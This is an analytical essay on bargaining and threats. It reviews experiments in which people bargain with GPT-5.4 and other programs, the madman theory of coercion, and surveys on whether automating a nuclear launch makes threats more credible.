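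The participants' stated beliefs don't settle this either. Before playing, they all predicted people's opening offers, and those about to face GPT-5.4 also predicted the model's. That group expected about the same from both. The survey had no question about what the model would accept, which is what a proposer needs to estimate. Afterwards, people who had faced the model were somewhat more likely to say they had probed for their opponent's minimum, but the difference was only marginally significant.

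Other research also suggests that people don't simply expect machines to settle for less. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which consumers imagined haggling over a price. Their counteroffers stayed closer to the original offer when it came from an algorithm, because they thought an algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. People may see an algorithm's price as the result of a calculation, and so as less open to argument than a seller's opening bid.

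### Refusing the model's offers

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 games. A responder can't gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points at stage 2 would be worth only 40 to her. Still, people who knew that nobody would receive the model's points refused 14% of its offers below 50, about the same as the 15% they refused from humans.

People's feelings differed more than their decisions. Those who faced the model reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced humans, and were less likely to say that they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers. In the last five rounds, people were significantly less willing to accept unfair offers from humans than from the model. So although overall refusal rates were similar, a difference may have emerged with experience, but this is based on few refusals.

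When two people failed to agree at stage 1, they ended with nothing in 11 of 15 cases. In the group that faced GPT-5.4 without a beneficiary, this happened in only 5 of 38 cases. The model's generous counteroffers, which averaged 58 points, probably explain much of this difference. But the model also gave up points by making them. It refused offers in the 20s and 30s and then asked for 40 points that were worth only 16 by that stage.

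Some people would rather not bargain with a machine. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022), in *For What It's Worth*, ran an ultimatum experiment with 480 people in which responders chose what kind of opponent to face. According to Fu and colleagues, many preferred a human even when this cost them money.

### When a participant may receive the machine's earnings

In the beneficiary group, Fu and colleagues paid each participant according to a random draw. Half the time, participants received the points they had earned in one of their own rounds. Otherwise, they received the points GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against someone else. Points that a participant left to the model could therefore become another participant's pay.

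Having a human beneficiary made people more willing to accept the model's offers but no more generous in their own. They refused 3 of its 126 offers below 50, compared with 18 of 129 in the group without a beneficiary. Fu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but that test treats every decision as coming from a different person, and there were only 26 people in each group. A regression that allows for repeated decisions by the same person still finds a significant difference, but the evidence is weaker.

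Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers held such a strong bargaining position that concern for the beneficiary couldn't outweigh it. A simpler explanation is that proposers have to give up their own points to help the beneficiary, while responders don't. A responder who accepts 40 points earns money for herself and leaves 60 for someone else.

The payment rule also meant that a participant's own points counted only half the time, so participants who refused an offer gave up less on average than those in the other groups. This should have led to more refusals, but there were fewer, which is a reason to take the effect seriously.

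It is less certain that concern for another person caused it. The researchers didn't state outright in the instructions that a participant's choices could affect someone else's pay, because they didn't want to hint at what they were looking for. In a survey afterwards, 24 of 26 people said they had known, but the question revealed the rule, and 15 said it hadn't influenced them much. Some may have misread the rule and thought the points they left to the model could come back to them.

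### When participants know who gets the money

von Schenk and colleagues stated the beneficiary explicitly. Participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves. Some played the dictator game, and others played a game in which the partner had first made a move that was either kind or unkind. These are the rates at which they chose the less selfish option in the two games combined:

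| Partner, and who receives its money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A human | 30% |
| A machine, another participant receives it | 24% |
| A machine, its programmer receives it | 24% |
| A machine, no information | 14% |
| A machine, the machine "earns" it | 13% |
| A machine, nobody receives it | 9% |

Participants shared less with a machine whose money went to nobody than with a human partner. Most of that difference disappeared when the machine's money went to a person, but participants still shared less than they did with a human partner, even though a person received the money in both cases. Von Schenk and colleagues think the machine may have made that person seem more distant to participants.

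They also estimated that participants who were already ahead would pay about 53p to raise a human partner's earnings by £1, about 31p if the partner was a machine with a human beneficiary, and close to nothing if it was a machine without one. Participants disliked having less than their partner about equally in all six groups. They returned a partner's kindness only when a human stood to gain.

This suggests that people treat machines worse partly because they think a machine has no use for money. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues describe, agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement that a machine can behave as if it desires money, if programmed to, averaged 65. People could therefore expect a machine to bargain hard and still think they owe it nothing.

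In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) similarly found that participants generally didn't treat human and algorithmic opponents differently, but were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when a human would benefit from the algorithm's earnings.

### Why describing the AI as a delegate made little difference

Godazgar and colleagues told half of their participants that the group might include independent AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. If acting for a person helps a machine, players labelled AI should have done better in the delegate condition. The gap in earnings was £0.160 a round with independent agents and £0.148 with delegates, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.848).

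This is weaker evidence against a benefit than it looks. The researchers had decided in advance that a change of about 7p would be large enough to matter, and their test narrowly failed to rule out a change that large (p = 0.051). The data are compatible with delegation removing nearly half of the gap or making it somewhat larger.

If delegation really has little effect, the reason may be how it was described. Participants in the bargaining game were told who was making the decisions, whereas von Schenk and colleagues told people who would get the money. The bargainers had to work out for themselves that a low offer to a delegate would cost a person money, and they had at most two minutes a round to bargain.

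The number of players could also matter. In the dictator game, the beneficiary is the only person a participant can help. In a group of three, giving a delegate more points may leave fewer for another player who is openly human, so a participant who wanted to be fair to people could still have favored that player over the delegate.

People may also think less of someone who sends a machine to bargain, as they may have done when ChatGPT decided for a player in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. Delegating may make that person seem to care less about the other players or to want an advantage over them.

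The three experiments differ in the game, the machine and the wording, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test whether participants had overlooked the human beneficiary by repeating the three-player game with one added sentence stating that a named player receives everything the AI earns.

In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, 42% of participants who had no information about the machine's earnings said afterwards that nobody received them, compared with 18% of a separate group that read the same instructions but had no money to divide. Such self-serving guesses also matter outside the laboratory, since companies often don't disclose who profits from their chatbots.

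## When a threat from an irrational-seeming opponent works

Suppose the recipient in an ultimatum game could speak first and warned the proposer that she would refuse any offer below £5. If he thinks she cares only about money, he has no reason to believe her. If he offers £2, refusing would cost her £2 and gain her nothing, so he expects her to accept. Any threat that would hurt the person carrying it out has this problem. A union that calls a strike costs its members their wages, and a government that starts a nuclear war risks its own cities. The more rational the union or government seems, the easier it is to assume that it is bluffing.

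A threat is *credible* if its target thinks the other side will probably carry it out after a refusal, and *effective* if the target gives in. Seeming irrational can make a threat more credible, but a target who fully believes it can still have good reason to refuse.

### Commitment and shared risk

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, gave two answers to this problem. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to back down. The recipient in the ultimatum game could sign a contract that fines her £10 if she ever accepts less than £5. Accepting £2 would leave her £8 worse off than refusing, so the proposer should believe that she would refuse it. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, and the proposer has to know about it before he makes his offer. An automated threat, which a machine will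 carry out without a further human decision, is the same kind of commitment.

Schelling's other answer applied to threats so destructive that nobody would carry them out on purpose. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he imagined two climbers tied together near a cliff. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can walk onto loose ground near the edge, where he might slip. The other only has to believe that he might fall, not that he wants to die. Similarly, a government that puts its forces on alert during a crisis creates some risk of a war that neither side has chosen. The side less willing to bear this shared risk has a reason to give in.

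Neither method requires anyone to seem mad, since a calm person can sign a contract or walk towards a cliff. But Schelling also thought that seeming irrational could help, and he called some features of rationality "strategic disabilities". *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) describes two of Schelling's examples, an anarchist fanatic and patients in a mental hospital. Other people believe them when they threaten to harm themselves, so they often get what they want.

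### The madman theory

The nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave the first full account of what people now call the *madman theory* in a 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness". He imagined a "blackmailer" who threatens another state with war unless it meets a demand. If war would be terrible for both sides, the blackmailer does better by being "convincingly mad", and Ellsberg described two ways to seem mad.

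A blackmailer can make an extreme threat believable in two ways. One is to be unpredictable, so that opponents think the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is to be consistent and predictable but want unusual things. For example, a ruler who doesn't mind losing a million soldiers can threaten war without bluffing. MIT Center for International Studies' *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* illustrates the madman theory with a game of chicken between a small car and a larger one. The small car would suffer more in a crash, but if its driver is too drunk to weigh the danger, the other driver may have to swerve.

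The name "madman theory" comes from Richard Nixon. According to the memoirs of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. He planned to spread the word that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, to beg for peace within two days. Ho died in 1969, and the two sides didn't reach a peace agreement until 1973.

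Ellsberg did not think Nixon had got the idea from him. He told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

A threat that carries only a 1% chance of war still gives the target a reason to give in if war would be more than a hundred times as bad for the target as giving in, and if giving in removes the risk. Giving in may not remove the risk when the opponent might do anything.

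### When giving in is worth it

Someone facing a threat has to compare what she expects to lose if she complies with what she expects to lose if she refuses. Let *D* be her loss from meeting the demand itself, and *H* the threatened harm. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that she suffers the harm if she refuses, and *q* her estimate of the chance that she suffers it even if she complies.

Refusing costs her *p* × *H* on average. Complying costs her *D* for certain, plus *q* × *H* on average. She should therefore give in only if *D* + *q* × *H* is smaller than *p* × *H*, which is the same as:

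(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *D*

The threat's credibility affects only *p*. The chance *q* depends on *assurance*, which is the target's belief that the harm will not follow if she complies. Whether the threat works depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, which is how much safer she becomes by giving in. Schelling made the same point about a guard who threatens to shoot anyone who takes one more step. The threat works only if people also believe he won't shoot those who stop.

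Consider two opponents who make the same demand, with *H* = 100 and *D* = 20:

| | Steady opponent | Erratic opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after refusing (*p*) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Chance of harm after complying (*q*) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Expected loss from refusing | 30 | 50 |
| Expected loss from complying | 20 + 5 = 25 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| (*p* − *q*) × *H* | 25 | 10 |
| Better choice | Give in | Refuse |

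The erratic opponent's threat is more credible, because the target thinks refusing him is more likely to end in harm, but it is less effective. Complying with the steady opponent makes her 25 percentage points safer, which is worth giving up 20. Complying with the erratic opponent would require her to give up the same amount to become only 10 points safer. He would have to convince her that *q* was below 0.30 for complying to be the better choice.

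The target may also be able to get rid of the opponent, for example by attacking first. Suppose that she would lose 40 by doing this, and that it would end the danger. She wouldn't do it to the steady opponent, because she can expect to lose only 25 by complying. Against the erratic one, she can expect to lose less this way than with either of her other two options. A reputation for madness could therefore lead to an attack that a calmer opponent would have avoided.

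Kydd and McManus (2017) reached a related result in a mathematical model of crisis bargaining. When a state can still attack after the other side meets its demand, a lower cost of war can make it harder for that state to get its way peacefully. Its threat becomes more believable, but the target also fears that conceding will leave the target weaker before the next conflict.

The condition above assumes, for simplicity, that the target cares only about her average losses and that the harm is equally bad whether or not she complied. Some people would refuse out of pride or anger, as recipients do when they turn down a low offer, while others would give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of disaster. Giving in may also invite more demands, in which case the target loses more than *D* by complying.

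### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus argues that earlier researchers got mixed results partly because they treated madness as one thing. She distinguishes leaders who seem to calculate rationally but have extreme preferences from leaders who seem to act without weighing the consequences, for instance in a rage. Either kind of madness may be *situational*, appearing only on certain issues or when somebody provokes the leader, or *dispositional*, affecting everything the leader does.

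McManus makes her argument in words, but it translates easily into *p* and *q*:

| How the leader seems mad | McManus's example | Chance of harm after refusal (*p*) | Chance of harm after compliance (*q*) | Predicted effect on the leader's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences on one issue | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Much higher | Little change | Helpful |
| Irrational when provoked | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Somewhat higher | Little change | Potentially helpful |
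| Extreme preferences on everything | Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration | Much higher | Higher | Harmful |
| Irrational in general | Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration | Higher | Higher | Harmful |

A leader who would accept any loss to get one province can make a very believable threat to go to war over it. Neighbours can give up the province without expecting him to demand the rest of the country. A leader who loses his temper when people defy him also gives them a reason to comply, but a weaker one, because he might calm down. Some opponents who would give in if war were certain would risk defying him.

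General madness gives opponents less reason to comply. If a leader always wants more, each concession leads to another demand, and opponents may prefer to fight before he gets stronger. If he attacks because of mood swings or delusions, what they do has less effect on whether he attacks them.

In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had called him "half mad" that month, but after meeting him told the cabinet that he showed "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that British officials saw Hitler as rational but willing to go to extremes to unite German nationals, and that they gave in partly because they believed, or at least hoped, that he was extreme only about that issue. His threat worked because *q* seemed low. In March 1939, German troops occupied most of the remaining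 Czech lands, which made it obvious that the British had been wrong, and Britain soon changed course and promised to defend Poland.

McManus chose these four leaders because their opponents saw them as mad in different ways, and she presents the cases as illustrations. Britain's willingness to fight also mattered in 1938, so that case can't show how much difference Hitler's apparent madness made.

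### What happens to leaders with a reputation for madness

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2021) tested the theory on many more leaders. McManus used the language of news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed, then looked at military disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The article first appeared online in 2019, and McManus (2020) corrected a coding error that had affected all the main results. The figures here are from the corrected version.

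She asked how often other countries started disputes with these leaders, and how often a country responded militarily when one of these leaders started a dispute with it. For the first question, she used 62,384 observations, each covering one pair of leaders in one year. For the second, she used 759 disputes, and the targets responded militarily in 42% of them.

McManus reports coefficients from a statistical model, which are hard to read directly. The table converts them into percentages for a case in which another country would otherwise have a 1% chance of starting a dispute with the leader in a given year, and a target would otherwise have a 42% chance of responding militarily:

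| Leader's reputation for madness | Another country starts a dispute with the leader | Target responds when the leader starts a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.6% | 35% (not a significant difference) |
| Strong | 8% | 59% |

The percentages in the first column rise sharply for leaders with a strong reputation for madness. They would fall if seeming mad frightened opponents into leaving a leader alone. This result held up in all of McManus's robustness checks, including when she used only non-American news sources and when she counted only disputes with deaths.

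The finding still doesn't prove that a leader's reputation for madness caused the disputes. Journalists may call a leader mad because his country is already heading for conflict. McManus reduced this problem by using each leader's reputation from the year before and accounting for disputes he had recently started, but hostility between countries can build over many years. A few leaders also strongly influence the results. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 most influential observations in this part of the analysis.

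The evidence that targets resist mad leaders more strongly is less reliable. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes. The effect disappears when McManus measures reputation over five or ten years instead of one, and it is no longer significant when she leaves out quotations in news reports. It is safer to conclude that a strong reputation for madness doesn't help than that it hurts.

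A slight reputation for madness may help leaders of weaker countries. When a leader's country had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power, targets were less likely to respond to a leader with this reputation than to one without it. McManus thinks weak countries benefit because their opponents have less to fear after making a concession. In the condition for giving in, a high *q* matters less when the opponent is weak.

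Her results on who gets attacked fit that explanation less well. The weaker the leader's country, the more a reputation for madness increased the chance of being targeted. This may be because a weak opponent is easier to attack or remove, so a frightened neighbour has less reason to put up with the danger.

### Surveys and negotiation experiments

Survey experiments can separate the effect of a leader's reputation from everything else about him, which historical data can't, because researchers can describe the same crisis to everyone and change only how mad the leader seems. McManus has since run a survey and several survey experiments. According to a talk summary in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but also makes it harder for him to promise peace credibly, especially when his reputation for madness is very strong. Perceived madness therefore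 raises both *p* and *q*.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) found somewhat more support for the madman theory. In its five survey experiments, seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages against foreign opponents but did the leader significant harm at home. That harm could also weaken the leader's position abroad, because an opponent who expects the leader's own public or officials to restrain him has less reason to believe the threat.

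Schwartz and McManus agree that madness can make a threat more believable. They differ more on how much this helps a leader once people also consider what happens after a concession. Survey experiments isolate the effect of a reputation well, but respondents don't have to live with the result of giving in, so a government facing a real threat may worry more than they do about the next demand.

Some negotiation experiments also support the madman theory. McManus cites ones in which people conceded more to negotiators who showed anger or switched unpredictably between emotions. In many negotiations, though, a deal ends the dispute and the angry negotiator cannot attack afterwards. If *q* is close to zero, anything that raises *p* makes a threat more effective. This may be why unpredictability works better in negotiations than between hostile states.

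A leader who only pretends to be mad also has to convince people. Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose 2017 study McManus cites, found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Planning to seem mad is a sign of calculation, so opponents who notice the plan have less reason to fear the madness. Samuel Seitz, a researcher interviewed for MIT Center for International Studies' *Do madman tactics work?*, also blames the tactics' poor record on failures of signalling, credibility and reassurance.

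Latham (2026), a political scientist, argues in a commentary that volatility no longer works without clear objectives and visible limits. The other side needs a clear objective to know what it has to do, and a visible limit gives it some reason to think the demands will stop there. A leader who seems willing to do anything at any time offers neither. Latham thinks madman tactics are least effective when politics is already chaotic, which makes sense if people expect trouble whether or not they give in.

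### Bargaining with programs that never concede

A computer program can be stubborn without seeming angry or deranged. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which people bargained over money and might meet a computer player that never lowered its demand. The programs were real and much simpler than any LLM. The experiments tested a theory by Abreu and Gul (2000) about how a few stubborn bargainers affect everyone else.

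In a simplified version of the theory, two players have £10 to divide, and both demand £6. If one concedes, she gets the remaining £4 and the other gets £6. If neither concedes, both get nothing. Holding out is worth more than conceding only if the chance that the opponent concedes is greater than two thirds.

Suppose human opponents concede 80% of the time. Holding out then earns £4.80 on average, more than the £4 from accepting. Now suppose a quarter of opponents are programs that always demand £6 and never concede. The chance that an opponent concedes falls to 60%, and holding out earns only £3.60 on average. The player should now accept the £4, even though most of her opponents are people who would probably concede.

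Those people can take advantage of this by acting like programs. If a person also demands £6 and refuses to move, the opponent can't tell whether they are facing a person or a program, and may concede for the same reason.

In the full theory, players can concede at any moment, and the money loses value while they wait. Waiting also changes what they believe about each other. If an opponent has a 25% chance of being a program at the start, and half of the remaining human opponents concede each minute, an opponent who is still holding out has a 40% chance of being a program after one minute and a 57% chance after two. People can therefore build a reputation for stubbornness by waiting, although waiting costs both sides money.

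The participants broadly behaved as the theory predicts. Many copied the programs' demands, while others conceded at the outset by asking only for what the programs' demand would leave them. But aggressive demands were more common and standoffs longer than the theory predicts. Apparently, participants were either too optimistic about how soon the other side would give in, or disliked giving in enough to accept the losses from delay.

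Of McManus's four types, these programs are closest to a leader with extreme preferences on one issue. They demand a particular share and will lose everything rather than accept less. Assurance is also perfect because the game ends as soon as somebody concedes, so a program can't take the £6 and then ask for the other £4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to stubbornness when *q* is zero, but it can't show how they would respond to a stubborn machine that could make further demands.

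It also doesn't measure the effect of labelling an opponent as a program, because participants didn't know whether a particular opponent was one. That uncertainty made it worthwhile for people to copy the programs' demands. If the programs had been labelled, people would have had less reason to hold out against them in the hope that they were bluffing, and anyone copying their demands would have been easier to identify.

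Stubbornness is also less useful against someone who can walk away. Compte and Jehiel (2002) showed in theory that a good enough alternative can remove the advantage of pretending to be stubborn. If a player can leave the £10 game and collect £4.50 elsewhere, she has no reason to accept £4 from a program or a person. A program that can't lower its demand will lose the deal, but a person who was only copying the program can still make a better offer.

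## Experiments on threats carried out by machines

A leader could try to make a nuclear threat more credible by handing a computer the decision to carry it out. If the computer will launch the missiles as soon as the other side crosses a line, that side can't hope that the leader will lose their nerve. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people find such an automated threat more convincing, using two surveys of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs).

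### Putin's decision or a computer's

The surveys described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another. In the story, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and in the second, the automated system was switched on.

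Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which shows how credible they found the threat. They also said how strongly they would support crossing it, which shows how effective the threat was.

| Survey | Effect of automation on credibility | Effect of automation on backing down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | Perceived chance of nuclear use rose by 12.3 points | Strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20% |
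| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Rose significantly | Same direction, but not significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | None, about 39% in both versions | Support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |

The 2023 survey stated that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could have an override. They removed it in 2024, along with the matching sentence about Putin. Each member of the public read one of the two versions, but each MP read both, in random order.

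Even in the 2023 survey, automation changed fewer minds than the doubling of strong opposition suggests. Support for crossing the line varied by only about 5 points across versions, from 42% to 47%. Much of the increase in strong opposition must therefore have come from people who would otherwise have been undecided or mildly opposed. In a later commentary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that the three surveys' results are not fully consistent.

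### More danger whether or not NATO gives in

By the condition for giving in, backing down makes sense when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crosses the line, *q* is the chance if it doesn't, *H* is the harm from an attack, and *D* is what Britain loses by leaving Estonia without that help.

In the 2023 survey, automation raised *p* by 12.3 points on average. Respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line, which is close to *q*. Automation raised this estimate by more than 13 points. Respondents therefore thought the computer was more dangerous than Putin whether or not NATO crossed the line, and the average gap between *p* and *q* didn't grow and may have shrunk slightly.

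By this condition, the average respondent has no more reason to back down when a computer decides, yet respondents did back down more readily. The averages may hide differences between people. For example, automation might raise *p* by 25 points for half of respondents and *q* by 26 points for the other half, so that both chances rise by about 13 points on average. The first half would then have a much stronger reason to give in, and the second half a weaker one. If most of the second half already wanted to defend Estonia, their answers would hardly change, so total support for crossing the line would fall. Schwartz and Horowitz have published their replication files, so other researchers could check this by subtracting each respondent's estimate of *q* from their estimate of *p*.

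The question about mistakes is also an imperfect measure of *q*. It leaves out deliberate attacks after NATO has complied, for instance if Russia makes a second demand and NATO refuses it. Respondents may also have expected Russia to switch the system off after the crisis. If so, they could have thought that backing down would shorten the time in which a mistake could happen.

Alternatively, people may respond to the total danger without comparing the two options. Someone who hears that a computer controls nuclear missiles may just want everyone to keep away from it. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly suggest that fear of an accident could make a target more willing to back down. But for a target who wants to minimise expected losses, this fear is a reason to back down only if backing down makes an accident less likely.

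Respondents may also have thought differently about blame. If Putin decides whether to launch, NATO can cross the line and still regard a nuclear attack as his choice, but if a computer will launch automatically, NATO makes the last human choice. Respondents might therefore have been more reluctant for NATO to cross the line in the computer's case, even if they thought an attack was equally likely in both. The surveys didn't ask about responsibility, so this explanation is untested.

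A target frightened of an automated system could also respond by arming itself. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's own nuclear weapons, but found no significant effect on either. They think this may be because reading about any explicit nuclear threat already made respondents feel so threatened that their answers had little room to change.

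This suggests that the effectiveness of an automated threat depends heavily on how reliable the machine seems. A machine that always launches when NATO crosses the line, and never launches otherwise, would give NATO the strongest reason to comply. A faulty one might be just as likely to launch after NATO crosses the line, but NATO would gain less safety by complying. An override would let Putin stop a mistaken launch, which lowers *q*, but it would also let him back down, which lowers *p*.

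### Why MPs were more willing to back down

The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they saw almost no difference in danger. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions, and they didn't think accidents were significantly more likely with the automated system. Yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when a computer would decide, a net change of 10 or 11 people out of 117 (p ≈ 0.02).

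Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that the MPs were less certain of their estimates for the automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain or reason with a computer as they can with a person. Because one possible outcome was nuclear war, this uncertainty may have made backing down more attractive. They compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent even if God may not exist, because the possible loss from not believing is so large.

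Uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself change the expected loss. An MP who is sure the chance is 39% and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69% should expect the same average loss. The second MP will be more willing to back down only if she dislikes uncertainty or gives extra weight to the worst case. She may also be unsure how the system would behave if NATO complied, which would make complying less attractive too.

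The second explanation is that MPs would find it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down if they could point to an unprecedented automated system. In the condition, this lowers *D*, because an MP who can blame the machine loses less by giving in. A threat can therefore become more effective without anyone finding it more credible. This would also explain why the MPs changed their support for crossing the line without changing their estimates of the danger.

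The survey didn't test either explanation, and its design may have contributed to the result. An MP who had just estimated a 40% chance for one version may have given the same figure for the next to seem consistent, which would hide a difference in credibility. Reading the two versions together could also have made the MPs notice the contrast between a human and a computer and react to it more strongly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such effects are usually small, but with so few people, even a small one could have affected the result.

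### The machine or the leader who switched it on

The two versions differed in more than whether a human or a machine would decide. In the automated version, Putin had also made an extra public announcement and switched on a system that could start a nuclear war without him. Respondents may have concluded that he was unusually determined or reckless. A reckless leader raises both *p* and *q*, as McManus argued about seemingly irrational leaders in general. The public's answers in 2023 followed that pattern.

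The surveys therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the machine itself. A third version could help, with Putin handing the decision to a general under strict orders to fire if NATO crossed the line. If people found the general as convincing as the computer, the effect would come from Putin giving up control. If they found the computer more convincing, they would probably be assuming that a general might disobey and a computer wouldn't.

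People may have good reason to think that a human would disobey. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was a computer error and didn't report an attack to his superiors. A fully automated system would have had nobody in Petrov's position. The chance that someone like Petrov might intervene makes a human-controlled threat a little less credible, but it also makes complying safer.

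Respondents also didn't have to wonder whether the automated system existed, because the story said that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. In their commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz explain that this would be hard to establish in a real crisis. Governments wouldn't share the source code, in case an enemy found a weakness in it. If automated threats work better than ordinary ones, a leader also has a reason to pretend to have such a system, to gain that advantage without the risk of an accident.

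A partly believed claim would still have some effect, but probably a smaller one. If respondents thought there was a one-in-three chance that the system was really on, and otherwise judged the threat as they would one that Putin controlled, the 12.3-point increase in the 2023 survey would fall to about 4 points.

People might also doubt that a leader would give up so much control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

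The closest historical precedent, a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, left the final step to a human. It was built to make sure the Soviet Union could retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, if the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

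Horowitz also argues that governments are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a government known to have this confidence announced that it had automated its missiles, opponents would have more reason to suspect a bluff. They would find the claim easier to believe from a government that feared losing its leaders or missiles in a first strike.

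### Tying hands and showing willingness to pay

A leader who hands a launch decision to a computer is *tying his hands*. He gives up little at first, but backing down later becomes harmful to him or impossible, which changes what he will do if the other side refuses his demands. Governments can also make a threat credible with a *sunk-cost signal*, by spending resources at the start that they can't recover whatever happens. For example, they might mobilise an army that they don't strictly need, to show how much they already care about winning.

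Machines make tying hands easier, but they can weaken sunk-cost signals by reducing the sacrifice needed to send them. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) analyses this problem theoretically and reports no experiments. It groups autonomous weapons with remotely controlled drones because both spare soldiers' lives and cost little to deploy.

To see how a sunk-cost signal works, suppose a disputed territory is worth 20 to a determined government and 10 to a half-hearted one. The opponent will give up the territory if convinced the government would fight. Mobilising an army costs 12, so the determined government would gain 8 by mobilising, but the half-hearted one would lose 2. Only the determined government has a reason to mobilise, so the opponent can take the mobilisation seriously. If drones cut the cost to 3, both governments would gain by mobilising, so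 the opponent could no longer tell them apart.

Whether this matters depends on how much a war would cost. Sterbenz and Trager assume that a government will fight if the value of the prize, multiplied by its chance of winning, is greater than the cost of war. Suppose that both governments have an 80% chance of winning:

| | Expected gain from fighting | War costs 2 (weak opponent) | War costs 15 (strong opponent) |
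|---|---|---|---|
| **Determined government** | 16 | Would fight | Would fight |
| **Half-hearted government** | 8 | Would fight | Would not fight |

A weak opponent doesn't need to know which government it faces, because either would fight. Cheap autonomous weapons therefore make threats against weak countries more credible. Sterbenz and Trager agree on this point with Amy Zegart, who argued in 2018 that armed drones make threats credible by lowering the cost of fighting.

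A strong opponent needs to know whether a government would accept heavy losses, and sending cheap drones doesn't show that it would. Sterbenz and Trager give the example of two nuclear powers. If one sends drones against the other, it hasn't shown that it would accept nuclear destruction at home. They expect such governments to keep using older signals that require greater sacrifice, such as *tripwire forces*, which are troops stationed near a border in numbers too small to win a battle. If the enemy attacked, many of these troops would die, which would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war.

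Sterbenz and Trager also predict that powerful countries with cheap autonomous weapons will make more threats over smaller issues. That could weaken assurance, although they don't put it this way. A weak country that gives in to one such threat has little reason to think it will be the last, and might do better to resist at the start. They also expect powerful countries to rely more on their reputations for carrying out threats, which would give both sides another reason not to back down.

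### A wargame with crewed and uncrewed forces

In a wargame, people play the governments or armed forces in an imagined conflict and decide how to respond to each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the think tank RAND, used one to explore conflicts between forces with AI and autonomous systems. It concluded that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits what Sterbenz and Trager say about tripwires. A country whose drone is shot down loses only equipment and can decide to do nothing, but it faces much more pressure to respond if the aircraft had a crew.

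However, the RAND researchers also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Players in the game even changed how autonomous their systems were to show determination. A player who gives a weapon more freedom to act gives up some control over what happens next, as Putin does in the Estonia survey. The game therefore offers some support for both ways of using machines and people to make a threat.

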